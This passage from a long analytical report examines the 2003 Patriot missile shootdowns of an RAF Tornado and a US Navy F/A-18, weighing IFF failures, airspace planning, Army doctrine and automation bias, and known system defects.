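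The damage from a reprimand depends mostly on where the general files it. According to the U.S. Army's *The GOMOR Appeal Process*, the general can file it locally or in the soldier's permanent record. The chain of command can see a locally filed reprimand, but promotion boards can't, and the Army removes it after three years or when the soldier changes post, whichever comes first.

A reprimand in a soldier's permanent record stays there for the rest of their career, where promotion boards can read it, unless an appeal succeeds or the Army removes it for another reason. The U.S. Army's *GOMOR and Letters of Reprimand* says it can be grounds for denying promotion or discharging the soldier, who generally has seven days to write a rebuttal. *Administrative Reprimands* calls a permanently filed reprimand a "slow poison" because it often ends a career gradually. These papers describe the Army's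 current system, and some details may have differed in 2003 and 2004.

No public source shows whether a general ever issued the reprimand to the tactical director. Hawley reports only the board's recommendation, which a general could decline to follow.

Frushour's statement that no disciplinary action was warranted suggests that the recommendation was not followed, but it isn't conclusive. The Army treats a reprimand of this kind as administrative, so an official could truthfully say that nobody had been disciplined even if a general had issued one. A locally filed reprimand would also have left little trace. NBC News' *Army: Officer reprimanded after friendly fire* reported that, in a later case unrelated to Patriot, an officer whose weapon had killed a fellow soldier in Iraq in 2008 received a reprimand that his promotion board did not see. The officer rose to captain, and officials would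 not give further details.

Apparently nobody was publicly disciplined for either shootdown. It is not known whether the tactical director was privately reprimanded or faced less formal consequences.

### Why the findings took 20 months

Central Command already believed in April 2003 that a Patriot was responsible, according to CBS News. By 22 August the naval commander had written the letter describing the tactical director's apparent failings. The public summary came more than 15 months later.

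In February 2004, Army spokespeople told Riggs that commanders couldn't discuss the shootdowns until both investigations were finished. The Tornado findings came out that May, but White's family and the public waited until December for the findings on the F/A-18. Frushour said the delay was because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings. She did not know its outcome. She said the findings were released on a Friday evening because Central Command had to notify the family first.

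This gives a formal reason for the delay, but the review might have been routine, or it might have changed what Central Command was prepared to say about the people involved. The Army board may have recommended the reprimand, only for more senior officers to reject it before December 2004. That would reconcile Hawley's account with Frushour's, but no published evidence supports it, and Hawley does not date the board's recommendation.

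### What remains classified

The lawsuit against Raytheon came closest to making the missing evidence public. In December 2007, Judge Stearns refused the company's first request to dismiss the case, and both sides began gathering evidence. White's family wanted to question, under oath, three current or former Army officers said to have "first-hand knowledge of the shoot-down incident". Raytheon asked the Army for its investigation reports and Patriot's rules of engagement.

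Stearns halted this process in June 2008 so that the government could decide whether to intervene. That September, the Secretary of the Army, Pete Geren, asserted the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if releasing it would endanger national security. Geren claimed it for two kinds of information:

- technical details of Patriot's design, performance and vulnerabilities, including its IFF equipment and the software that classifies tracks
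- the rules of engagement and operational orders that applied to the battery that shot down White's aircraft

Stearns examined a classified statement from Geren in private and upheld the claim. He accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but concluded that Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. He dismissed the lawsuit on 17 December 2008, which ended the family's attempt in that case to question the three officers.

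The privilege covers the orders and rules of engagement of the battery that shot down the F/A-18. Without them, nobody outside the military can compare what the tactical director did with what the procedures required, or assess how serious the violation was. For the Tornado, by contrast, the Ministry of Defence published enough about the self-defence rules to show why the Patriot crew were allowed to fire.

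## The view that failed identification equipment and airspace planning were to blame

Some critics and investigators argue that the decisive failures were in equipment and planning rather than in the Patriot crew's actions. They argue that the crew that shot down the Tornado could not recognise it because its transponder had failed and their battery lacked codes and communications equipment, and that planners had sent returning aircraft past Patriot radars. The argument is much weaker for the F/A-18, because the public findings do not attribute that shootdown to an IFF fault.

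### How suspicion fell on the Tornado's crew

Trench Art quotes Lambeth's history on the "early speculation" that either the Tornado's crew had failed to identify their aircraft properly to allied radar controllers, or the Patriot operators had misread its IFF signal. The American military suggested that the Tornado's transponder might be to blame, according to The Irish Times' *'Missile error' behind RAF jet deaths*. Almond (2004) recalled in *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* that the allies blamed each other at the time.

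Government Executive cited reports that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft and that its beacon could not communicate with the air defence system. The claim about the beacon was plausible, because British auditors had complained a year earlier that the country's IFF was not fully compatible with that of its allies. The Mail & Guardian's *Urgent review of friend or foe ID technology* (2003) mentions this complaint, but also quotes a US Air Force general, Daniel Leaf, as saying that RAF jets used the same IFF system as American ones and that Patriot should have recognised the Tornado.

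The RAF board's findings support neither report. The board concluded that the Tornado had followed the published procedures for its return and that its IFF was silent because of a fault the airmen did not know about. Ground crew had tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and it worked. An RAF unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and reported no problem with this one. The navigator had checked the switches, and the board ruled out external damage.

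The remaining explanation was a failed power supply, and the investigation found that some such failures might not show up in the cockpit. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that a warning light should have come on, but that the power failure had disabled it too.

The power failure is an inference, but there is good evidence that the transponder had not been replying for much longer than the last minute. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. According to Almond, radar units that had tracked the strike on Baghdad later reported that the Tornado's IFF had not worked after takeoff. The airmen may therefore have flown to Iraq and back without anyone telling them that their IFF was not working.

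Their checks could not have revealed the fault, because a correctly set switch does not prove that the aircraft is replying. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the procedures did not include a positive challenge and response, in which another station queries the aircraft and confirms that it answers. The Rapier unit should have provided a similar check at take-off. McCarthy suggests that the unit's equipment may have failed, or that its crew may not have challenged the aircraft or noticed the missing reply.

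The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, published in 2007, states that the board's inquiry took 12 months, against a target of 14 weeks. It attributes the delay partly to a study of the Tornado's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and partly to difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format.

### What a reply would have changed

The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout the engagement, so it could have received a reply if the Tornado had sent one. The board reasoned that a reply would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and so prevented the engagement.

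Shukla reports in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that the other Tornado in the pair, the lead aircraft, landed safely, and according to The Cove its IFF was working. This fits the board's reasoning, but the comparison is rough because the two aircraft may not have descended along the same path or come within view of the same battery.

Mode 1, the unencrypted code, should have given the battery a second way to recognise friendly aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board thought the battery might have had trouble obtaining them because it lacked direct voice and data connections to its battalion. McCarthy explains that the data link normally delivers such settings. Without it, the crew would have had to get the codes from another source and enter them by hand.

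Almond reported that the battery should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal. In its published conclusion, the board said only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which it could not have done if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. Without the codes, the battery was relying on a single electronic check that could fail without warning.

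### A battery without its communications equipment

According to Almond, the battery had arrived in Kuwait only a month earlier, before its communications equipment. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks when they fired.

The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Cove adds that the crew might have learned that the aircraft was one of a pair and was following the published airspace measures, and might then have overridden the computer.

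That information would have had to arrive almost at once. McCarthy judges that the radio relay through the neighbouring battery was too slow to settle the question during the engagement. The Cove puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes, but even that would have left little time to relay a question and answer. A data link could have shown the crew other units' identifications on screen before the Tornado began its descent.

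McCarthy holds the battalion partly responsible because it let the battery operate without a data link or Mode 1 codes. The battery was protecting troops at Camp Doha, the land commander's base in Kuwait, from the real danger of Iraqi missiles. McCarthy could not tell whether the battalion had weighed that protection against the risk of misidentifying a friendly aircraft. The Army later recognised the danger of batteries working alone. Its post-war briefing advised that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units," Government Executive reported.

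### Routes that ignored the batteries

The Tornado was on the route set out in the published procedures. According to the Ministry of Defence, the route might have been different if the people who wrote those procedures had considered the locations of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. The board listed a "breakdown in planning and communication" as part of this factor.

The air operations centre and the land commander's headquarters each had liaison staff, but McCarthy concludes that they were apparently ineffective. The procedures governed height and speed as well as route. McCarthy describes the Tornado as making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until just before the approach and then dives towards the runway. This protects the aircraft from ground fire, but Patriot's computer could misclassify such a steep descent as a missile attack.

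Accounts differ on where the battery was. McCarthy places it near Camp Doha, and The Times places it on the Kuwaiti-Iraqi border. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says it was protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait. If it was protecting an airfield, planners should have expected friendly aircraft to descend towards the radar regularly.

Patriot crews had a rule for aircraft with faulty IFF. Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a Patriot battery, told FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* that an unidentified aircraft in a safe corridor "still cannot be engaged". He said airborne radar crews or the air operations centre should identify it instead. This rule would not have protected the Tornado once the computer had classified it as a missile, but a route that avoided the battery could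 have.

The board also found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading, and counted this as a contributory factor. The published summary does not explain what was wrong with them or how they contributed. This is the weakest item in the case against the planners, because the airmen could use the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The board concluded that they did not know, so better instructions alone would probably not have changed what they did.

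At a 2006 inquest in Oxford, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable", according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*. He blamed "glaring failures" that led the battery to label the Tornado an anti-radiation missile instead of recognising it as a coalition aircraft. This was harsher than the government's statement two years earlier. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes the defence minister Ivor Caplin as saying that "no single cause was to blame". Both could be right, since an accident with many causes can also be preventable in many ways. But Walker's criticism, as reported, was about how the battery misidentified the aircraft, so it does not place the main blame on the Tornado's transponder.

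### A weakness that exercises had already exposed

The Defense Science Board gave this view its broadest support. It found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and called this hardly surprising, since many training exercises had shown the same thing. The Board was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support for a robust fix. It recommended repairing Mode 4 and adding other protections, such as safe return corridors.

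The Army's own briefing supported this view. Government Executive reported that earlier exercises and tests in the region had shown that electronic means positively identified too small a proportion of aircraft, with "too many points of failure". One was that so many stations were querying the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded. The briefing recommended relying more on procedural methods, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft.

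Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former director of operational testing, told the magazine that tests in the early 1990s had already exposed communications problems in identifying aircraft. In an official report in 1995, he had attributed some of these problems to the services' different message formats and methods of matching tracks. If two systems' tracks of the same aircraft are not matched, a correct identification by one system may not help the other.

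The Defense Science Board found that this problem persisted in 2003. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis, the Navy's shipborne air defence system, did not routinely exchange and match their data, although people tended to assume they did. The necessary links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". Fixing one battery's communications would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

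However, the Board did not link Mode 4's poor performance to either aircraft. The Tornado probably had a failed power supply, which is different from a general weakness in Mode 4. The Board's finding supports the narrower criticism that commanders had good reason not to let a battery depend on Mode 4 alone.

### Why a silent transponder is not enough

A missing IFF reply left an aircraft unidentified, but Patriot's computer would classify it as a missile only if its flight profile also met the system's criteria, which the RAF board considered too broad. An RAF source told FlightGlobal in 2004 that unreliable IFF between coalition aircraft and Patriot remained a "chink in our armour", but also said Patriot's targeting was so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its criteria for an engagement.

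The poor record of Mode 4 also counts against treating the silent transponder as a full explanation. The Defense Science Board gives no failure rate, but "very poorly" suggests that missing replies were not rare. If replies had failed on just one sortie in a hundred, that would have been about 410 sorties during the war. American batteries shot down only two friendly aircraft, so a missing reply must usually have been harmless.

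McCarthy treats the misclassification and the failure to identify the Tornado as two separate inadequacies, each directly responsible for the accident. They overlap because the missing IFF reply contributed to the misclassification. The board's reasoning about Mode 4 does not show that the IFF failure was the decisive cause, because although a reply would have prevented the shootdown, narrower classification criteria might have done so too.

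Soon after the shootdowns, the Los Angeles Times also objected that a broken transponder could explain one incident but was unlikely to explain three, counting the F-16 that a Patriot radar had locked on to. Coyle went further in an interview reported by The Irish Times, saying that the accidents showed a problem with Patriot, "not with pilot error, not with identification systems". His claim is too broad for the Tornado, given what the RAF board found, and is hard to reconcile with his own criticism of identification and communications.

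His remark fits the F/A-18 better. Central Command attributes that shootdown to a misidentification by two batteries and a breach of procedure, and a working transponder might not have helped if the missile on the screen was a false track. White had also described flying routes that kept aircraft away from Patriot batteries, so some planning of the kind missing for the Tornado seems to have existed.

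Poor data sharing is the part of this view that applies best to the F/A-18. Unlike the Tornado battery, the batteries on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown were in contact with their command post, but that contact only reinforced the mistake. An AWACS, which was outside the Patriot system, had reportedly identified the aircraft correctly, and the operators needed that identification.

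## The view that Army doctrine and training set the operators up to fail

A better data link might have told the Patriot crews that their targets were friendly, but they would still have had to believe that information over the symbol on their screens. Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory argue that the Army had spent more than a decade teaching crews to trust the computer, had put inexperienced people at the consoles, and had never worked out what it expected them to do when the computer was wrong.

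### From the crews' vigilance to the Army's choices

The laboratory's work began in 2004 with an e-mail from Major General Vane, who asked how to make soldiers vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The director of Hawley's organisation forwarded the e-mail to Hawley, who explained that Patriot crews had shot down aircraft they shouldn't have. Hawley wasn't surprised, because he thought such incidents had been likely ever since the Army first switched Patriot to automatic mode and assumed it had nothing more to do.

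According to Hawley's 2007 account, General Vane was already worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance", their "lack of cognizance" of what was on their displays, and their "absolute trust in automation". The first two are complaints that soldiers failed to pay attention or to understand, whereas an organisation can teach soldiers to trust automation.

Vane wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were "almost inevitable", as Hawley puts it. He did not want another reconstruction of the shootdowns, which the boards of inquiry had already produced. His question widened the investigation from a few minutes at a console to 25 years of Patriot's history, and made an institutional answer more likely than an individual one.

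The project, Patriot Vigilance, took up most of the summer and autumn of 2004. The researchers read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. In describing the method, Hawley does not say whether they spoke to the soldiers who had fired. They observed training a year too late for direct evidence of how the Army had prepared those soldiers, but what they saw matched the Army board's findings about training before the war.

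The team presented its answer as a "logic model", a diagram of the conditions that led to the shootdowns. Hawley describes the model as a broad, conceptual explanation, not a step-by-step account of what the operators did. He warns against blaming the crews too much, because their shortcomings stemmed from decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

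### The chain of causes

The chain starts with what the team called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to people without considering how this will affect human performance. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers and testers paid little explicit attention to what the leftover tasks were, whether operators could reasonably perform them, how the Army should train operators for them, or how the operators' performance would affect the reliability of the whole system. The most important leftover task was overruling the computer when it misclassified a track.

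Nobody explained the system's weaknesses to its users, which made this worse because crews were unlikely to watch for errors they had never been told about. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that this information did not reach operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures.

The other was a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that the Army board used this phrase to describe both Patriot's developers and its users. Developers kept looking for technical cures for misclassification, such as artificial intelligence and better ways of recognising targets, while the machine and crew together remained unreliable at classifying tracks.

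The 1991 Gulf War led the Army to act on this faith. The Army had originally advised against automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scuds without shooting down any friendly aircraft. Hawley does mention anecdotal reports of close calls caused by classification and identification problems. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army came home "very full of itself" about the system, in Hawley's words, and complacency led to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode.

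By 2003 Patriot's culture emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. This is reasonable advice against a ballistic missile, because people may die if the crew delays. The old warning against automatic mode had concerned aircraft, so it could easily have seemed out of date once Patriot's task was missile defence. But the computer first had to decide whether a track was an aircraft or a missile. Hawley writes that users still believed the system would not confuse the two, and unless that belief was true, the doctrine was unsafe wherever friendly aircraft were flying.

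Training reinforced the doctrine. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains the Army board's complaint about "rote drills". Much of the training before the war taught crews to respond to a given cue with a set action. Such drills work well for moving or setting up a battery, where the right steps hardly vary, but the Army taught crews to fight an air battle in much the same way.

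The same paper divides the knowledge needed for complex decisions into three parts: facts and rules, the ability to work out what to do in the situation at hand, and the ability to carry out the decision on the equipment. The researchers saw instructors teach the facts in classrooms and how to operate the equipment on simulators, but spend little time on how to work out what to do.

That gap is serious because computers already apply fixed rules well. Hawley and colleagues use a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished practised physical actions, actions that follow a stored rule, and reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Machines can take over most of the first two, so the operator mainly contributes reasoning. A crew that has learned to answer a missile symbol with a launch only adds a second rule to the one the computer has just applied.

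Units had little chance of discovering this because their evaluations tested the same drills. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for the result: crews believe they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines, then find that the routines restrict them when something unexpected happens.

The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the battery's engagement control station and the battalion command post, the two places where somebody could have questioned a track. Hawley adds that after the 1991 war the Army reduced its crews' experience level and the amount of training it gave them. In Armed Forces Journal he describes Patriot units as "very turbulent places personnelwise". Some of the turnover he saw came from fighting two wars at once, which would hardly apply to crews at the start of the Iraq invasion. But a considerable amount came from the Army's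 normal personnel system, which moved people on before they had mastered a job that takes several years to learn.

The evidence for this link is weaker than for the one about drills. Neither account gives figures for training length or crew turnover, or describes how experienced the soldiers who fired in 2003 were. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", which means only that they had completed the training the Army required.

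The chain ends in automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on an automated system's reports or recommendations. In Hawley's view, the conditions for it were in place before any Patriot battery fired a missile in the war. On this view, the Army had produced the "absolute trust" that troubled Vane, even if it appeared in the behaviour of individual soldiers.

### Why people are poor monitors

Research on automation gives general reasons to expect problems in jobs like the Patriot operator's. Hawley and colleagues describe a "Catch-22 of human supervisory control", in which designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the machine is wrong. That person has to outperform the machine in the cases where it is most likely to fail.

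Hawley and colleagues cite studies showing that even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little is happening. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log to stay alert, but they can make entries without thinking about what the entries mean.

Another is the loss of situational awareness, the knowledge of what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who actively controls a process builds this picture while working, but one who only monitors it has to build the picture in a hurry when something goes wrong. Hawley reads Vane's "one minute of panic" as describing Patriot crews trying to do this.

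Reliability can also make matters worse. If a system is right for long enough, operators may stop making sensible checks and pay less attention to information that contradicts it. Hawley and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated command and control in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

Inattention fits the events of 2003 least well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked for an IFF reply before firing, and the crews near Karbala were on high alert. Everyone involved seems to have been watching the screen, but they lacked a practised way of questioning the system's label for a target. Too much trust in the system is a better explanation, and the Army was more clearly responsible for it.

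Even trust in the display is an imperfect explanation, because the soldiers Riggs interviewed had seen many false tracks and knew the display could be wrong. But the track near Karbala did not look like the false tracks they had seen, so their experience may have made them more confident that it was real.

### How a crew can make the system automatic

Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise machines. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.

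Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to levels five and six. If an operator approves every engagement, semi-automatic mode works like automatic mode with a slight delay.

For this reason Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He reports that air defence systems such as Patriot had been required to have "positive human control" for roughly 20 years, but that nobody had clearly defined what this meant. In his experience, decision makers and developers believed they had met the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console.

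Hawley (1994) had made a similar complaint long before the war, in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*. He wrote that semi-automatic mode kept Patriot operators involved by making them perform keyboard entries and switch actions better left to the machine, which gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role. He doubted that they did, and wrote that positive control required far more than "perfunctory participation".

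The Ministry of Defence states that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so a person probably decided to fire. Hawley's argument implies that the crew may still not have exercised judgement. If they had learned to treat the computer's classification as settled, they did little more than confirm that the rules of engagement allowed them to fire.

### What Hawley wrote before the war

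Hawley says he foresaw the problem. In 1992, while working on a project about automated command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, he read the available research on people and automation and concluded that the Army was "headed for trouble" if it continued to use Patriot in automatic mode. He urged system and training developers to be cautious, without success, and wrote a paper to focus the discussion. It summarised the research and applied it to air defence, but he did not publish it at the time.

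After the invasion of Iraq, Hawley gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer who had been a lead technical specialist on the inquiry. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992, and said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

That endorsement is impressive, but outsiders cannot check it against the original. The version Hawley and colleagues published in 2005 discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites research from as late as 2004, so readers cannot tell which passages date from 1992.

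The 1994 report is better evidence because it describes work done between October 1992 and September 1993, when Hawley was employed by a contractor. In it, Hawley warned that automation could reduce operators' situational awareness and erode their skills. He wrote that the problems caused by badly designed automation often became most apparent during critical events and at a high operating tempo. He had also observed that military users tended to train for automated systems much as they had for manual ones. Citing another researcher, he noted that operators can easily lose track of which mode an automated system is in. By his later account, a tactical director made this mistake in 2003.

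But the 1994 report contains no warning about mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles and no advice against Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley called automation essential to air defence. As a remedy, he wanted to test a more flexible kind, in which operators could hand tasks to the computer and take them back. He also suggested that good computer aids might let less skilled people perform satisfactorily with significantly less training. He later insisted on the need for expertise, and in 2017 he acknowledged that he had once been more optimistic.

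The report therefore shows that Hawley had identified the general problem a decade before the accidents, but not that he forecast them. He writes that specialists in human performance are very good at predicting the kinds of error a system will produce but very weak at predicting when, or how often, they will occur.

### How far other investigators agreed

Hawley quotes the Army board as concluding that Patriot was "too lethal" to be in the hands of crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise such a weapon required on a modern battlefield. This is hard to reconcile with its reported recommendation of a reprimand for one officer, unless the board thought that limited training could not fully explain the officer's error.

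The RAF board also blamed doctrine and training. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado battery's crew had received training that concentrated on recognising generic threats, rather than on the particular threats from Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Training on the Iraqi threat might have led the crew to ask how likely it was that Iraq had fired an anti-radiation missile at them, and training on false alarms might have given them a routine for checking whether the alarm was real.

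These two boards are not fully independent sources on the doctrine. The Ministry of Defence writes that crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley quotes almost the same words, and says that several unattributed quotations in his report come from the classified board reports. The British and American investigators shared their evidence, so both accounts may report a single finding.

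The Defense Science Board is a more independent source. It finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, and its list of briefings includes none from the Army Research Laboratory. It heard from the Army, Central Command, the Air Force, the Center for Naval Analyses and Raytheon. The Board criticised Patriot's largely automatic protocol and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training. Hawley and colleagues quote an unclassified extract from the full report calling for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

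A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Board's report had confirmed that the system performed as designed. This is compatible with Hawley's case, because a system can work as designed and still be wrong for the situation in which an army uses it. In the same article Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, said that operators appeared to have too much confidence in Patriot's ability to choose targets. He thought they could probably have more say in the decision to fire without slowing it much.

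A later paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. It identifies training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias. If that is right, the Army could have adopted a different doctrine with the same technology. But a Navy cruiser with Aegis, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hawley lists that disaster among the well-known precedents missing from the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot.

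### Objections to the case

Hawley has a personal stake in this account. He had lost an argument with the Army in 1992, and the shootdowns let him say he had been right. His laboratory also specialises in human performance, so its finding that the Army had neglected human performance was not surprising. But Hawley is also hard on his own profession. He reviewed some 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot and found that specialists had missed "the elephants in the middle of the room": the erosion of effective human control and the need for operators with real expertise.

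A bigger problem is that the Army board's reports are secret. Its harshest criticisms of training are public mainly through Hawley's short quotations, and outsiders cannot see the evidence or qualifications around them. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board support the claims that crews learned to trust the system and were inadequately trained, but they offer no comparable public support for the claims about inexperienced staff and turnover.

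This explanation is also very general, because the same doctrine, training and personnel system applied to American Patriot units across the theatre, and nearly all of them got through the war without shooting down a friendly aircraft. It can explain why a crew would believe a false missile symbol, but not why the symbol appeared.

A defender of the doctrine could also point to its results. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Baker Spring, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Commanders who expected chemical warheads also had good reason to worry that crews would hesitate to fire.

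Hawley accepts much of this, including that a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together, requires a high level of automation. Operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and operators who trusted the machine too little would also be a danger. But Iraq never mounted such an attack on Patriot's defended areas. The Army therefore accepted the risks of a doctrine designed for mass attack in a war where that doctrine's advantages were much smaller.

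### Prudent use

Hawley proposes an alternative he calls prudent use, which has three requirements. Users have to accept that the system is fallible and build trust in it through experience, learning which situations call for closer scrutiny. Operators need real expertise, built over time by practising on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding. The military also has to change how it develops such systems. Hawley describes the usual process as an "irreversible waterfall", in which serious testing comes so late that there is rarely time or money to rethink the design.

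In 2003, meeting the first requirement would have meant treating a lone missile symbol among friendly traffic with more suspicion than a mass of symbols during a known Iraqi barrage. Meeting the second would have given crews the knowledge to make that distinction under pressure. Hawley's models are organisations such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, whose staff stay wary of their own operations even when nothing has gone wrong. He judged that Patriot units fell short of that standard in 2003 and still did in 2017.

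Hawley seems to have become less confident that training could solve the problem. In 2005 he and his colleagues recommended raising operators' skill, citing research that experts keep track of a situation with less effort and recover faster after an interruption. By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he was right, better training would have reduced the danger without removing it, and some of the blame belongs to the people who built and accepted a weapon that depended on such supervision.

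## The view that the Army and Raytheon left known defects unrepaired

Critics of the Army and of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, say both had more than a decade of warning. Patriot crews had "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises since the 1980s, and in the weeks before the invasion their screens showed missiles that did not exist. There is good evidence that the Army knew Patriot was dangerous to friendly aircraft, but the evidence that anyone knew of the particular faults behind the two shootdowns is more mixed.

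### The exercises

In Patriot tests during the 1990s, soldiers at the consoles fired simulated missiles at real planes, so mistaken engagements hurt nobody but showed what might happen in a war. Most public information about these mistakes comes from three news reports: UPI (2003), CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* and Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

| Date | Event | Reported result | Source |
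|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Green Flag, an exercise with simulated jamming | Batteries "fired on" friendly jets in missile zones 50 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent with IFF working | UPI |
| August 1993 | Test in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft and air defences | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated fratricide | UPI |
| 1997 | Exercise | Problems with friendly fire | CBS News |
| March 2000 | Joint field evaluation | Patriot targeted friendly aircraft on two occasions | Boese |
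| April 2002 | Exercise | Simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces | Boese |

Before Patriot, American fighters and ground-based missiles operated in separate zones to avoid each other. Patriot's range extended into the fighters' zones. The Green Flag figures come from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major, and cover jets that had strayed from their own zone while jamming blocked both IFF and radio. Restoring IFF removed most of the errors, but a pilot who had strayed still faced a 6 per cent chance of being shot at by his own side, which is high.

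In a 1996 report, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called the results of the 1993 test "disturbing". CBS News quotes a Pentagon report from the same year that described Patriot as having "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. The two reports may cover the same trials, so they may not be separate warnings.

Researchers had also worked out a partial remedy, which was for crews to wait 60 seconds after acquiring a target before they fired. A paper at a 1995 workshop on military simulation, which UPI describes, found that friendly aircraft within Patriot's range strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. Waiting would reduce the likelihood of fratricide by 86 per cent without letting more hostile aircraft through. The rule was only for aircraft, since a crew with 90 seconds to stop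 a short-range rocket could hardly wait for 60.

The later exercises are better evidence that the problem survived the upgrades of the 1990s. A spokesperson for Joint Forces Command, which confirmed the errors of 2000 and 2002 to Boese, said the last of them happened less than a year before the invasion. The military also confirmed to CBS News that in one case a Patriot would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation if it had carried real missiles.

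None of these reports explains why the batteries engaged friendly aircraft. A crew can make that mistake even when the computer correctly classifies a track as an aircraft, if nobody has identified the aircraft as friendly. The failure at Green Flag seems to have been of this kind, since restoring IFF helped so much. In 2003 the error came earlier, when the computer showed the crews a missile instead of an aircraft. So the exercises prove that the Army knew Patriot might shoot down friendly aircraft, but not that it knew the computer might mistake an aircraft for a missile.

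### How the computer recognised an anti-radiation missile

The classification criteria that the Tornado met were the clearest design fault in either shootdown. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, not on missiles from around the world.

Broad criteria make the computer less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile but more likely to mistake something else for one. Which error is worse depends partly on what is in the sky. A great many friendly aircraft were flying over Kuwait, and an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was very unlikely, because aircraft usually launch such missiles and, as Central Command reported after the main fighting, no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. On the third day, commanders could not have been certain that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground, but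 they had good reason to think it likely.

The Army sent Patriot to many countries, so it made some sense for the basic software to recognise many missiles. That does not explain why nobody narrowed the criteria before a war against one country whose weapons American intelligence had studied for years. Perhaps the software made this difficult. The Ministry of Defence does not say whether Raytheon or the Army chose the criteria, or who could have changed them, so it is hard to divide the blame between them.

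The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on lessons from the war, reports that soldiers generally had minimal knowledge of Patriot's "initialization tabular data," the values a crew loads when starting the system. According to the paper, they had little idea where these values came from or how they affected the air battle. If the values included the classification criteria, few people in a battery would have known how broad those criteria were.

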